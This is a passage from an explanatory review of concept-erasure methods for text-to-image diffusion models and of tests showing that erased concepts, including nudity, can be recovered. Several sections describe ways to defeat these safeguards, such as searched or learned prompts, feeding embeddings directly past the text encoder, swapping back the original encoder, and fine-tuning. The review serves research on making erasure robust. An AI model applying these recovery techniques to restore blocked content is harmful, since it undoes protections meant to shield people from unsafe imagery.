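An empty prompt also contains no information about the scene. A model that treats a prompt for a nude person in a garden like an empty one may lose the garden, and perhaps the person too. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, address this with a method called PAIR, which gives the network a separate safe target for every training picture. They create the pairs as follows:

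1. Stable Diffusion generates pictures of the unwanted concept, and a classifier discards those that don't clearly show it.
2. An image-editing model changes only the unwanted part. It dresses a nude figure, replaces an artist's style with a generic one, or removes an object from the scene.
3. Automatic measures of similarity discard pairs in which the rest of the picture has changed too much.

PAIR then takes ESD's formula and replaces the empty prompt with the safe half of the pair. If $x$ is the unsafe picture and $x^*$ the safe one, with captions $c$ and $c^*$, the network trains towards

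$$\Phi_{\theta}(z_t, c^*, x^*) - \eta\left(\Phi_{\theta}(z_t, c, x) - \Phi_{\theta}(z_t, c^*, x^*)\right)$$

An existing add-on, IP-Adapter, feeds the pictures into the cross-attention layers. The latent $z_t$ comes from adding noise to the unsafe picture, which avoids generating a latent from scratch at every training step. A final phase of training uses text alone, because users normally supply only a prompt.

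PAIR also limits how the weights can change. Kim and colleagues split each column of a weight matrix into its length and direction, and found that larger changes in direction went with greater changes to the layout of the pictures. They therefore start training from the directions that affect the unsafe pictures most and the safe ones least, so that the weights need to change direction less.

Kim and colleagues claim that PAIR achieves the best overall trade-off among the methods they compared, in tests that included human ratings. Part of their evaluation measures whether a picture keeps its original layout, which PAIR's training pairs teach and the other methods don't aim for. PAIR also depends on an editing model that makes sensible replacements, and on being able to produce the unwanted pictures for the training pairs. That is acceptable for Van Gogh's style, but producing sexual images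 of children would be a crime in many countries.

### Changing the text encoder

The text encoder comes before the image network, so editing it changes the embedding itself. When Orgad and colleagues tried this for TIME, it was slower and worked less well than editing the key and value matrices. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues (2023) later made the encoder a more attractive target by tracing where a text-to-image model stores visual attributes. They found that these attributes depend on the first block of layers in CLIP's text encoder, while in the image network the same information is spread over many layers.

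Basu and colleagues used this finding in Diff-QuickFix, which makes a closed-form edit to a single matrix in the encoder's first block to redirect, for example, "Van Gogh" to "painting". Lee, Kim and Hwang tested Diff-QuickFix on nudity in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), using 931 prompts from I2P. The share of unsafe images fell from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions also fell, from 31.0 to 27.3. They also trained the first block to give random outputs for the unwanted concept. That left only 0.8% of the images unsafe, but the CLIP score fell to 18.7, so the model was no longer drawing what the captions asked for.

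Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to the kind of information in the first block. Earlier research found that an encoder's early layers produce a loose collection of partial features, which only the last layers combine into a definite meaning. Many concepts share the early features, so scrambling them for one concept damages others.

Their own method, HiRM, separates the layers it changes from the layers it uses to measure the error. It trains the first block only, but judges the result by the output of the last block:

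$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - a\,r_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoder's final output for token $t$ of a prompt with $T$ tokens, $r_t$ is the output that should replace it, and $a$ sets how strongly to push. In one version of HiRM, $r_t$ is a random direction, so there is no safe target in the usual sense. Lee and colleagues borrowed this idea from a method for language models. In the other version, $r_t$ is the encoder's output for a broader category, such as "painting".

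For nudity, which has no obvious broader category, HiRM constructs a target. It treats the difference between the embeddings of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment" as the direction of nudity. It then subtracts that direction from the embedding of a nude prompt, which leaves the rest of the scene in place.

*TEA* also trains the encoder, using a discriminator that tries to tell unwanted prompts from safe ones. Its developers justify this with a bound. The image network is frozen, so it depends on the prompt only through the embedding. Let $R_{\text{unwanted}}$ be the share of unwanted prompts that lead to an unwanted picture, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the same share for safe prompts. Then

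$$R_{\text{unwanted}} \le R_{\text{safe}} + D$$

where $D$ is the largest difference that any classifier in a suitable class can achieve between the share of unwanted embeddings it flags and the share of safe ones. Suppose safe prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 30% of the unwanted embeddings and 5% of the safe ones. Then at most 26% of the unwanted prompts can still lead to nudity. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart, both lead to nudity equally often.

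The bound is correct, but it gives less protection than it seems to. It covers prompts like those in the training set, not an unusual description that somebody has searched for. It also depends on the best possible classifier, while TEA trains one discriminator that looks at a single token at a time and could miss a difference visible in the whole prompt.

TEA's developers report that training takes seconds and doesn't slow image generation. Because the encoder could meet the training objective by making safe prompts look unsafe, a second loss keeps the safe embeddings close to their original values. The discriminator receives embeddings of both safe and unsafe prompts from the current version of the encoder. When the safe embeddings came from a fixed copy instead, the discriminator quickly became too good at telling the two apart to provide a useful training signal.

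Several image models can use the same edited encoder, which is a practical advantage but also makes the edit easy to undo. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a standard CLIP encoder that anyone can download separately, so a user who runs the model at home can restore the original.

### Removing the concept from activations

Moon and colleagues return to editing the key and value matrices with a formula, but they replace the embedding of the name with cross-attention activations. These activations are the outputs of cross-attention layers, and they depend on the unfinished picture as well as the prompt. They call their method PURE in the first version of the paper and CASE in a later one.

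PURE starts with the same six short phrases for the unwanted concept. For each phrase, it begins generating a picture from ten random starting points, running ten denoising steps from each. At each step, it averages every layer's activations over all positions in the picture, which gives 600 vectors per layer. It then finds the main directions in which these vectors lie, keeping enough to account for 95% of the variation. It does the same for the concepts to preserve.

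If $P_F$ is the projection onto the unwanted directions and $P_R$ the projection onto the preserved ones, the edit is

$$W = \left(I - P_F\,(I - P_R)\right) W_{\text{old}}$$

The bracket removes whatever lies in the unwanted directions, except the part that the preserved concepts also use. PURE deletes a component of the output without specifying a safe target to replace it, so it isn't a form of remapping.

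In this formula the correction is to the left of the old matrix, so it acts on keys and values after the matrix has produced them. UCE changes the response to embeddings that resemble the name, while PURE changes the keys and values of every word with a component in the unwanted directions. If "plumber", "red hat" and "moustache" each contribute a little in the direction of Mario, PURE removes those contributions, even though nobody listed the words.

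PURE erases a concept less completely when it also protects similar ones. Suppose there is one unwanted direction and one preserved direction, with similarity $\rho$. The edit leaves the preserved direction unchanged and shrinks the unwanted one to $\rho^2$ of its original length, so 36% of the unwanted component survives at a similarity of 0.6 and 81% survives at 0.9. A longer preservation set therefore weakens the erasure, as Moon and colleagues found when they erased Pikachu while preserving more and more other characters. Without a preservation set, Pikachu almost disappeared, but the edit also badly damaged the other characters.

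The reason for applying the edit to the keys is less clear. Activations are averages of values, so their directions have an obvious meaning for the value matrix but not for the key matrix.

The best evidence for using activations comes from a test in which Moon and colleagues changed only the source of the directions. With directions from text embeddings, the unwanted concept appeared in 39.2% of images, and related concepts survived in 61.3%. With directions from activations, the unwanted concept appeared in only 13.9%, while the survival of related concepts stayed nearly the same, at 60.6%. The activations have to come from several stages of generation. When they came from only one denoising step, the unwanted concept still appeared in 74.1% of images.

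Better examples can partly make up for a name's limits. When Moon and colleagues replaced the six short phrases for Pikachu with natural prompts, erasure improved for both the text-based and activation-based directions. Adding still more prompts made the text-based direction erase more but preserve other characters less well. The activation-based direction needed only a few natural prompts, and preservation improved as more were added.

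### The methods side by side

Moon and colleagues compared PURE with five other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using HUB, a benchmark that several of the same researchers published in 2025. They erased three styles, three characters and three celebrities, one at a time, and tested each edited model with 10,000 varied prompts for the unwanted concept. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of images that still showed the unwanted concept, and the second is the share that correctly showed a related concept.

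| Method | Cost | Styles | Characters | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | | 65.5% / 63.6% | 85.5% / 66.3% | 68.5% / 62.1% |
| UCE | formula | 37.2% / 14.0% | 1.1% / 48.2% | 0.2% / 47.4% |
| CURE | formula | 42.7% / 58.7% | 46.3% / 58.3% | 48.2% / 58.9% |
| PURE | sample runs, then formula | 20.7% / 60.1% | 7.7% / 59.8% | 10.2% / 60.7% |
| ESD | training | 10.3% / 40.8% | 1.4% / 31.0% | 7.8% / 46.7% |
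| MACE | training and formula | 18.9% / 45.4% | 2.9% / 33.7% | 0.1% / 34.1% |
| Receler | training | 3.3% / 28.7% | 0.6% / 15.2% | 2.0% / 39.9% |

CURE (2025), the closed-form method PURE is based on, takes its directions from text embeddings. Receler (2024) trains small extra modules in the cross-attention layers, partly on prompts designed to bring the concept back. PAIR, HiRM and TEA are missing because Moon and colleagues didn't test them, and figures from other benchmarks wouldn't be comparable.

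PURE preserved related concepts best in all three categories, but it didn't erase best in any. For characters, it left the unwanted concept in seven times as many images as UCE did. For styles, UCE was worse than PURE at both erasing the unwanted concept and preserving related ones. Moon and colleagues rank PURE first on a combined score that weights erasure, preservation, resistance to attack and general quality equally. A company that has promised to stop its model from drawing Pikachu might reasonably give erasure more weight and choose UCE.

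Running times are harder to compare. Moon and colleagues say training-based methods take minutes to hours per concept, but they didn't time them all on the same machine. PURE's sample runs take less time than that. With six phrases to erase and 54 to preserve, the runs total 6,000 denoising steps, about as many as the model would need to produce 120 pictures at 50 steps each.

FID on everyday captions differed little between the methods. It ranged from 12.9 to 14.6, compared with 13.2 for the unedited model, even though Receler had destroyed most related characters.

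The results for nudity depended heavily on the detector. In the first version of the paper, Moon and colleagues used Q16, which detects inappropriate content in general and flagged 35.2% of PURE's images and 22.2% of ESD's. In the later version they switched to NudeNet, which detects exposed bodies and flagged 1.6% of PURE's images and 15.2% of ESD's. PURE therefore seems to remove nudity but leave other content that Q16 flags. It also damaged concepts close to nudity, which appeared in 40.2% of images after the edit, down from 60.9%.

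Erasing many concepts remains a problem when the redirection is made in the activations, too. In a separate test without a preservation set, the average CLIP score for styles that were meant to be kept was 25.1 after PURE erased one style and 19.6 after it erased 100. UCE's score fell from 25.4 to 17.3.

### Models that process text and image together

All the comparisons so far used models with cross-attention. In newer models, such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, text enters through *joint self-attention*. The rows for the words and the positions in the picture form one long sequence in which every element can draw on every other, so information passes from the picture to the words as well as from the words to the picture.

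This breaks two assumptions behind UCE's formula. In the older models, every layer receives the encoder's original embedding for "Van Gogh", so the editor knows in advance which vector to redirect. In the newer ones, each layer updates the vector for his name before passing it on. After the first layer, that vector depends on the random noise, the denoising step and the unfinished picture, so there is no longer a single vector to put into the formula. The early layers can also spread information about Van Gogh to other words and to the picture, and redirecting his name in a later layer would miss that information.

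Carter (2025) claims that *TRACE* works on both kinds of model. It first changes the cross-attention matrices with a formula, then trains the network to move away from the unwanted concept, but only in the later denoising steps. The early steps mostly fix the layout, which many concepts share, so leaving those steps unchanged should limit damage to other concepts. Carter reports that TRACE beats earlier methods on FLUX, where methods adapted directly from Stable Diffusion tend to perform poorly.

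The theory behind the first step doesn't support such a broad claim. Carter's theorem covers cross-attention layers, not joint self-attention. It also concludes that a prompt for the unwanted concept will produce what the original model produced for the safe target, but the formula doesn't achieve this. In the earlier toy example, with the unwanted concept at $(1, 0)$ and the safe target at $(0, 1)$, Carter's formula sends both to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The edited model treats the two alike, but the edit has also moved the safe target, "art", halfway toward Van Gogh. The results on FLUX may still be real, since the training could correct this, but they come from a single-author preprint and need confirmation.

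Moon and colleagues tested closed-form edits more directly. They tried to erase characters from FLUX.1-dev and from SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model that still has cross-attention, and varied how many directions the edit removed. When the directions came from text embeddings, the unwanted characters appeared almost as often as in the unedited models across much of that range. When the directions came from activations, the characters appeared much less often on FLUX, and on SDXL they became rarer as the edit removed more directions. Other characters survived fairly well, even without a preservation set. The text-based version deletes directions instead of redirecting a name, so the test doesn't show how UCE would perform. But it suggests that a name's embedding is a poor guide to what these models draw.

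Editing the text encoder avoids the problem of joint attention because the encoder runs before the model mixes text and image information. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA had the lowest reported attack success rate among the methods compared. Lee and colleagues report that an encoder edited with HiRM also works in FLUX without further training. But FLUX has a second text encoder, T5, which supplies the detailed, word-by-word representation of the prompt. HiRM edits only the CLIP encoder, so a description of the unwanted concept still reaches the image network unchanged through T5.

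## Is the concept still in the edited model?

An edited model may stop imitating Van Gogh when a prompt names him because it has lost the ability to paint like him, or because it no longer connects that ability with his name. The pictures would look the same in both cases, so they can't show which happened. For a closed-form edit, part of the answer follows from the formula.

### Running the edit backwards

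In the two-dimensional example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the edited matrix, written in fractions, was

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/11 & 0 \\ 10/11 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, the unwanted concept produced the output $(1, 0)$. After the edit, the input $(11, -10)$ still produces it. The output's first coordinate is now one eleventh of the input's, so the input's first coordinate must be 11. That 11 also adds 10 to the output's second coordinate, so the input's second coordinate must be −10 to cancel it.

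This works because the edit left one eleventh of the concept's own coordinate in place, and a large enough input can amplify it. The penalty $\lambda$, which protects other concepts, leaves this remainder and so keeps the old output reachable. A smaller penalty leaves a smaller remainder. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it is 1/101, and the input needed is $(101, -100)$. In the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the top row of the matrix is zero, so every output's first coordinate is zero and no input yields $(1, 0)$.

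Much of this also applies to a real model. UCE sets each intended output to the old matrix's output for some embedding, so every new matrix is the old one multiplied by the same 768-by-768 matrix. If that matrix has an inverse, as it normally does when the formula includes a penalty, a single input makes all 32 edited matrices produce their old keys and values.

The old output is usually easier to reach than in the toy example, where the safe target has nothing in common with the unwanted concept. If the safe target is instead $(0.6, 0.8)$, the two overlap, as "Van Gogh" and "art" presumably do, and the input $(1.67, -1.33)$ restores the old output even as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. Choosing a close target to spare neighbouring concepts therefore also makes the old output easier to reach.

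But a user may not be able to produce an input that exists in theory. The vector $(11, -10)$ is about 15 times as long as the embeddings in the example. CLIP's text encoder rescales its rows to similar lengths, so no prompt could produce a row that long. Someone who runs the model on their own computer, however, can bypass the encoder and supply the vector directly. A prompt that only roughly restores the old output may also be enough to produce a recognisable picture.

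### Remapping what brings the concept back

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked for such inputs in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used UCE to redirect "nudity" to the empty prompt, with a weight of 0.1 each on preserving other concepts and limiting changes to the matrices. Given only the word "nudity", the edited model generated landscapes and other unrelated scenes. The team then calculated the embedding whose keys and values in the edited model would be closest to those the word had produced before the edit. Given that embedding, the edited model generated nude figures again.

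Their remedy, called RECE, treats the new embedding as another unwanted concept. It redirects that embedding to the safe target, calculates the next embedding that would restore the old output, and repeats. For nudity, the team stopped after three rounds, because the embeddings from later rounds no longer produced nude images and erasing them would only have harmed the model. The whole procedure took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE.

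In the toy example, such a round leaves the old output possible, but only from a much more distant input. If an editor redirects $(11, -10)$ to the original safe target with the same $\lambda$, the new matrix still has an inverse, but the old output now requires an input of about $(-235, 236)$.

Gong and colleagues generated one image for each I2P prompt and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts. NudeNet found 646 with the unedited model, 186 with UCE and 66 with RECE. These totals include feet, bellies and armpits, which most people wouldn't count as nudity. Without them, the figures are 304, 75 and 18, which makes RECE's advantage over UCE proportionally larger. RECE degrades ordinary images slightly more than UCE does. Its CLIP score on everyday captions was 30.95, against 31.26 for UCE, and its images differed somewhat more from the unedited model's.

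To limit this side effect, RECE adds a penalty that favours short embeddings. The proof behind it covers only the extreme case, an all-zero embedding, which leaves the model unchanged. The experiments support the penalty better, since a stronger penalty generally went with higher CLIP scores and smaller changes to ordinary pictures.

RECE is also limited by the word it starts from. In 60 images that the unedited model generated from the prompt "nudity" alone, NudeNet found 89 female body parts and one male. On I2P, RECE reduced female parts from UCE's 37 to 8, but male parts only from 27 to 10. Automated searches for prompts that bring nudity back still succeeded against RECE 48% of the time on average, down from 64% for UCE.

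These counts don't measure what a model still contains. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers filtered sexual images out of its training data, produced 485 exposed body parts on the same prompts, far more than the edited versions of 1.4. The filter surely missed some images, but the comparison shows that a model can do well on this test without cleaner training data.

### Seven methods, the same tests

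Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tried several ways of getting a concept back without changing any weights. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the ten Imagenette objects and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). One of them was also the lead author on UCE, so a bias against that method is unlikely.

They compared seven methods. UCE redirects each concept to the empty prompt, and RECE builds on it as described above. Two of the methods are versions of ESD. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains other parts of the image network. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise in 500 pictures of the unwanted concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to become better at the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches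 for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

In the test that recovered the most, the team kept the edited model fixed and learned a new embedding from 100 pictures of the concept. They also searched automatically for prompts that would bring the concept back. In another test, the original model began a picture of the concept and the edited model finished it. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the edit should have left alone.

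| Method | Plain name | Learned embedding | Searched prompt | Finishing after 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
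| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

When tested with the plain name, all seven methods look successful, and the best and worst differ by less than five points. When tested with the learned embedding, they differ by about 70 points, while the reported spread for each method is at most about four. A developer who tested only the name would have no reason to expect the edits to differ much.

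UCE did worst in all three recovery tests in the table and best at preserving unrelated concepts. When the UCE-edited model finished pictures that the original model had begun, the object appeared in 62.1% of them, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model. The object still appeared in 42.7% when the original model had completed only 5 of the 50 steps. RECE improved on UCE most clearly against searched prompts. It improved much less against learned embeddings, so a few rounds of remapping evidently leave many other inputs that can still produce the concept.

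### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two ways an edit could stop a concept from appearing. *Guidance-based avoidance* changes where the prompt steers the picture, so the model can still draw the concept if something else steers it there. *Destruction-based removal* makes pictures of the concept unlikely however the model is steered. A prompt for the concept would still steer such a model toward it, but the model would draw something similar instead.

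In the published abstract, Lu and colleagues write that the second mechanism reduces the "unconditional likelihood" of generating the concept, "potentially removing it entirely". Unconditional here means without a prompt. Even the strongest results in the table are evidence only that the edited model is less likely to generate the concept, which is a weaker achievement than removing its ability to do so.

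UCE is almost by construction an avoidance method, because it leaves the layers after the keys and values unchanged. Those unchanged layers are better evidence that Van Gogh's style remains in the model than any recovery test, because they don't require anyone to interpret pictures. Recovery tests matter more for methods that train the rest of the network, since the procedure alone doesn't show what has survived.

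One result fits the idea of destruction. When the prompt was just the erased object's name, the classifier recognised the object less often after gradient ascent than after UCE, but the gradient ascent images had a higher CLIP similarity to the name (24.3 against 22.4). This would be expected if gradient ascent produces images that resemble the object without quite depicting it, and UCE, which redirects the name to the empty prompt, produces unrelated ones.

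The team also looked at how the replacement pictures changed as they made the edits stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while both versions of ESD gave more varied pictures. They take consistency as a sign that the concept was destroyed, but concede that avoidance can produce it too. UCE, which wasn't part of this test, would be an obvious example of avoidance doing so, since an edit from "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" gives a consistent substitute without destroying anything.

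Some methods don't fit either category well. STEREO resisted learned embeddings, but the object returned in 21.2% of pictures when the original model had done 10 steps, compared with 3.2% when it had done 5. Task Vector resisted both of those tests, but when the team covered the middle of *The Starry Night* and had the edited model fill the gap, it produced a recognisable Van Gogh.

Stronger resistance also came with more damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent and STEREO kept only about 52% accuracy on these, compared with 75% for UCE. This complicates the comparison, because a model that has become worse at drawing everything will seem to have forgotten the erased concept particularly well. General damage can't be the whole explanation, though, because after gradient ascent the model could still draw about half of the unrelated objects but almost none of the erased ones. Seven methods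 are too few to show that strong erasure always damages unrelated concepts, especially as gradient ascent makes no attempt to protect them.

### How much do the tests give away?

Several recovery tests give the edited model examples of the removed concept. If the model then produces the concept, this shows that it can learn from examples, but is little evidence that the concept was still in the model after the edit. Similarly, someone who has never seen a French horn might draw one correctly after studying 100 photographs of it.

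The learned embedding is the clearest case. The technique behind it, *textual inversion*, was designed to teach image models new things, such as what a user's own toy or pet looks like, so its success doesn't prove that the edited model still contained the concept. But the embedding has far too few numbers to store a full set of pictures, so most of what appears in the image has to come from the network. An embedding trained on the same 100 pictures also recovered almost nothing from the model unlearned with gradient ascent. Something in the UCE model therefore made the concept much easier to draw, whether that was specific information about French horns or general information about brass instruments.

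A half-finished picture can provide even more information about the concept, because the layout forms in the early steps. If the original model has placed a tower and a pitched roof, a model that can draw buildings in general may well complete a church. A church completed after 5 of the original model's steps is stronger evidence that the edited model retains the concept than one completed after 10, because the original model has contributed less.

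Filling in a covered area is the weakest of these tests when a classifier scores the whole picture. The white square covered about 19% of the picture, so the visible part of a garbage truck may be enough to identify it whatever the model paints in the middle. The classifier recognised the object in 69.1% of the pictures completed by the UCE model and 61.7% of those completed by the gradient ascent model. Lu and colleagues also calculated CLIP similarity for the covered area alone, which is fairer. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO.

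They also designed a test that supplies no pictures. It adds extra random noise during generation so that the process might return to the concept. With UCE, the object appeared 21.9% of the time in this test, compared with 4.4% for the plain name. But the team made 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. If each picture independently had a 4.4% chance of showing the object, about 66% of these sets would include it at least once. Real failures cluster in particular objects and prompts, so the true figure would be lower, but choosing the best of 24 could still explain the whole increase.

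A search over prompts has fewer of these problems because it changes only the words. UCE's 26.8% on that test is lower than 71.2%, but it is stronger evidence that the concept is still in the model. Even so, a searched prompt may work by describing the concept, as the stocky plumber in red and blue did for Mario, rather than by acting as a hidden name for it.

A comparison with a model that never learned the concept would help most. If that model drew French horns just as often from the same learned embedding, the test would not be evidence about forgetting. If it drew them much less often, the difference would measure what the edit had left behind. Lu and colleagues compared edited models with one another and with the original, but not with a model of this kind. Training one is expensive for Stable Diffusion but should be feasible for a small model.

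Another option is to examine the weights without generating images. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports finding supposedly erased knowledge in a network's weights this way. This avoids giving the model hints, but it requires a method for reading what the weights compute, and it's unclear whether the paper's method would work on a network as large as Stable Diffusion's.

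### Rebuilding a picture from noise

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) gave the edited model the most information of all, the exact picture they wanted it to reproduce. They used *inversion*, which runs generation in reverse. It takes a finished picture and its caption and looks for a seed, the starting noise from which the model would produce that picture. They reasoned that a model that had really forgotten Van Gogh shouldn't have a plausible seed for one of his paintings.

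The researchers tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, though not every method on every concept, and measured two things. The first was how closely the model rebuilt the picture, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two images pixel by pixel. Higher values mean closer matches, and they treated 25 dB or more as high quality. For Van Gogh, the model edited with UCE scored 27.56 dB and the unedited model 27.61 dB. Both scores correspond to a typical pixel error of about 4% of the full brightness range. A detector recognised the style in 88% of the pictures rebuilt by each model.

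The team also measured how ordinary the seeds looked. They calculated how far the seeds for an erased concept were from real random noise in likelihood, and divided this by the same distance for everyday photographs. A high ratio would mean that the edit had pushed the concept into an unlikely region. For Van Gogh, the ratio was 1.51 with UCE and 1.76 with the unedited model, so the edit had, if anything, made the paintings' seeds look slightly more ordinary.

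Starting from unrelated photographs, the team also found at least ten widely separated seeds for each of five pictures per concept. The match was poorer here (23.09 dB for Van Gogh with UCE, and 23.22 dB with the unedited model), below their threshold for high quality. They suggest that with so many seeds, erasing a concept completely may be intractable.

These results are doubtful evidence of knowledge, because inversion also works on things a model has never seen. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, studied a model trained only on dog faces. They inverted pictures of human faces, churches, bedrooms and galaxies, and the model rebuilt them accurately. The model could follow a path from a picture of a church to noise and back without remembering churches, because the seed carried the information about the church.

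Rusanovsky and colleagues saw that inversion might be powerful enough to rebuild any picture, so they tried it on a scrambled one. They cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and inverted the result. The model rebuilt this picture at only 15 dB, and the seed for it was less likely than the seed for the intact church. This suggests that inversion does have limits, but a scrambled photograph is unlike any natural image, so the experiment can't show that rebuilding an intact church requires knowledge of churches.

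The measure of likelihood has a similar weakness. For a seed $z$ with $k$ numbers, it uses

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

which depends only on the seed's length. Two seeds of the same length count as equally likely even if they point in completely different directions. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, direction was what mattered. The distances and angles they report imply that seeds for human faces were within 1% of the length of seeds for dogs, and slightly closer to the length of real noise. Yet a simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart with 97% accuracy. A test based on length alone could therefore have concluded that the model remembered people at least as well as dogs.

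Even for a "likely" seed, the chance that a user will randomly draw one near it is negligible, because each seed in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 numbers. The plain-name test draws seeds in the ordinary way, so it is a better guide to what users will see.

Part of the disagreement is over what "memory" means. Rusanovsky and colleagues define it as the ability to generate an image, whether that ability comes from training on the image or from generalisation. By that definition, the dog model does remember churches, and an edit that leaves the model's general abilities intact could hardly remove the memory. In their tests, inversion still worked after each of the nine methods, so the results can't distinguish a method that hid the concept from one that destroyed it.

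Zhu and colleagues' work suggests a stricter version of the test. When they added randomness to the denoising steps, a rebuilt human face gradually turned into something more like a dog, because the output drifted back towards the kind of image the model had learned to generate. If a rebuilt church stayed a church when the same randomness was added in an edited model, that would be better evidence that the model still had the concept.

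### Restoring a weakened signal

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the original and edited models' internal responses to pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same street with a cat or a dog. To make the responses comparable, they use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They pick 30 features whose response to the concept weakened after editing, and add the original model's signal for those features to the edited model during image generation. As a control, they add a signal with the same values on randomly chosen features.

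For UCE, a detector then found cats in 76% of the test images, trucks in 62% and fire hydrants in 92%. With the random signal, the figures were 0%, 0% and 4%. Styles and characters mostly stayed suppressed, with Van Gogh returning in 15% of images and Monet and Pikachu in none. But a failed recovery is evidence only about the signal tried, and doesn't show that the model has lost the concept. When the team added a broader signal that wasn't restricted to a few features, the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet returned in some of the edited models.

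The high percentages also overstate the effect. They come from the better of two versions of the test, run on scenes that the team had already inspected. When Shi and colleagues fixed every choice in advance and generated new images of cats with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the restored signal and 0 of 48 with the random one. The effect is probably real, but much smaller than 76%. In a separate sample, three human raters looked for a recognisable cat in the scene that the prompt described. They found this in 10 of 20 images with the restored signal and 1 of 20 with the random one.

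The human ratings matter because detectors can respond to fragments of a concept. Some images had cat fur but no cat. Bicycles returned in every UCE image, but often as repeated frames that crowded out the person in the prompt. *PROBE* (2026), which tests erased video models, combines classifiers, CLIP scores and human judgments on the grounds that no single measure reliably separates a recovered concept from a detector's mistake.

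Shi and colleagues also added noise during generation, but allowed only one picture per prompt. This recovered the concept in 4% of images on average across 67 combinations of concept and method. The result supports the suspicion that much of the earlier success with noise came from choosing the best of 24.

Shi and colleagues' own test still gives the edited model a hint, because it uses a signal from the original model that can make a cat appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. The random control rules out that any disturbance of the same kind would bring cats back, but it can't show how much of the information about cats was already in the edited model and how much the signal added. Shi and colleagues say it remains unresolved how much information the edited model retained.

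They also ran a small test on a version of FLUX, erasing the English springer with the strict closed-form method of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 images with the restored signal and in 8 of 48 with the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

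## Does the concept come back when the model is trained further?

People who download Stable Diffusion often train it further on a small set of pictures to teach it a product, a character or a drawing style. Most of them have no interest in the concepts the developer erased. If this *fine-tuning* brings an erased concept back, they may unknowingly pass on a model that draws it.

Fine-tuning an edited model on harmless pictures need not show it any examples of the unwanted concept, whereas many of the recovery tests that leave the weights unchanged require them. Photographs of other actors, for example, contain no information about Andrew Garfield's face. If training on them makes a model draw him again, its weights must still have contained information about his face after the edit.

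### Seven edits, then a thousand steps of training

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) use the term *concept resurgence* for the return of an erased concept after later training. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE, MACE, ESD, SDD and three more methods that train the weights: EraseDiff, SalUn and SHS. SalUn and SHS first select the weights that matter most for the concept.

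The team then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on pictures of subjects similar to the erased concept. After erasing 100 celebrities, they used 250 pictures of ten others, such as Henry Cavill and Amy Winehouse. After erasing Iron Man, they used characters such as Gandalf and Simba. After erasing cars, ships and birds, they used things like trout, bees and roses. For unsafe content, they used I2P prompts whose images a classifier had never flagged. The table gives the share of images that showed the unwanted concept before and after this training.

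| Method | Type | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | formula | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |
| MACE | both | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| ESD | trained | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | trained | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | |
| EraseDiff | trained | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
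| SHS | trained | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | trained | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |

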